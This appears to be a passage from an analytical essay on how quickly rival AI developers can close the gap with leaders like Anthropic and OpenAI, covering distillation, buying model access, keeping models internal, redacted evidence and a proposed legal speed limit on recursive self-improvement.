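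The main Chinese developers, who publish most of the strongest open-weight models, look more like the second case. People usually say they are three to six months behind, but Second Thoughts estimated eight months after allowing for Chinese models doing better on tests than in real use. Part of that delay comes from their shortage of chips, so the gap in software alone is probably smaller than 3.3.

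If the leaders accelerate, the same delay leaves a rival further behind. If the doubled pace that METR found applied fully to software, progress of sixfold a year would become 36-fold. A rival eight months behind would then trail by a factor of 11 instead of 3.3. To keep the gap at 3.3, it would have to cut its delay to four months.

Rivals have several ways to catch up. The easiest used to be reading published research, since Google's researchers published both the transformer and the 2022 correction to how developers usually divided compute between larger models and more data. Leading American developers now publish little about their methods, while Chinese developers still describe many of theirs.

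A rival can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This costs little because the stronger model's developer has already paid for the expensive part. (Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the compute spent on such a model doesn't include the compute spent on the stronger one.) But the rival copies what the leader's model can do without learning how the leader built it. In the simple model, distillation raises the catch-up rate but not the rival's own rate of improvement, so it can bring the rival closer but can't put it ahead. Second Thoughts suggests that Chinese progress might slow if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down.

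Rivals can also speed up their research by buying access to the leader's model. Engineers at Google DeepMind prefer Anthropic's Claude to Google's own tools, and several reportedly threatened to leave if Google made them switch. A developer that sells its best model therefore shares much of the speedup with its competitors, as Bitmain did when it sold the S9 to other miners.

When a developer keeps its best model to itself, no one else benefits from it. In the spring of 2026, only Anthropic's engineers could use its strongest model, Mythos, for ordinary work. Kaplan's charts include three newer models, from August, September and November, that Anthropic had still not released in early December. The November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic has had the August model to itself for about four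 months, and if progress is sixfold a year, a four-month lead is a gap of about 1.8 times.

Competitors cannot buy or take apart an internal model, just as they could not with Monero's secret ASICs. Keeping a model internal also hides the leader's progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when internal models are counted. Tests of public models therefore probably understate the gap between the leaders and everyone else.

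Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company would have little reason to do this unless it thought rivals could use the information quickly. The redactions suggest that the catch-up rate would be high if know-how circulated freely, and that Anthropic is working to keep it low.

Keeping models internal strengthens the leader's feedback and slows its rivals' copying, and together these effects remove the limit on the gap. But the leader gives up the revenue those models would have earned, and employees can still leave and rivals can still make the same discoveries. Keeping models internal gives Anthropic less of an advantage over OpenAI, which had its own unreleased model in November. Two developers with similar internal models could stay close to each other while both pulled away from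 the rest.

Governments could also limit the feedback by law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement in an essay from late November. A limit that bound only the leaders would slow their research but not their rivals' copying, so the gap would narrow. Rivals could catch up by copying, but they would need their own discoveries to overtake the leaders.
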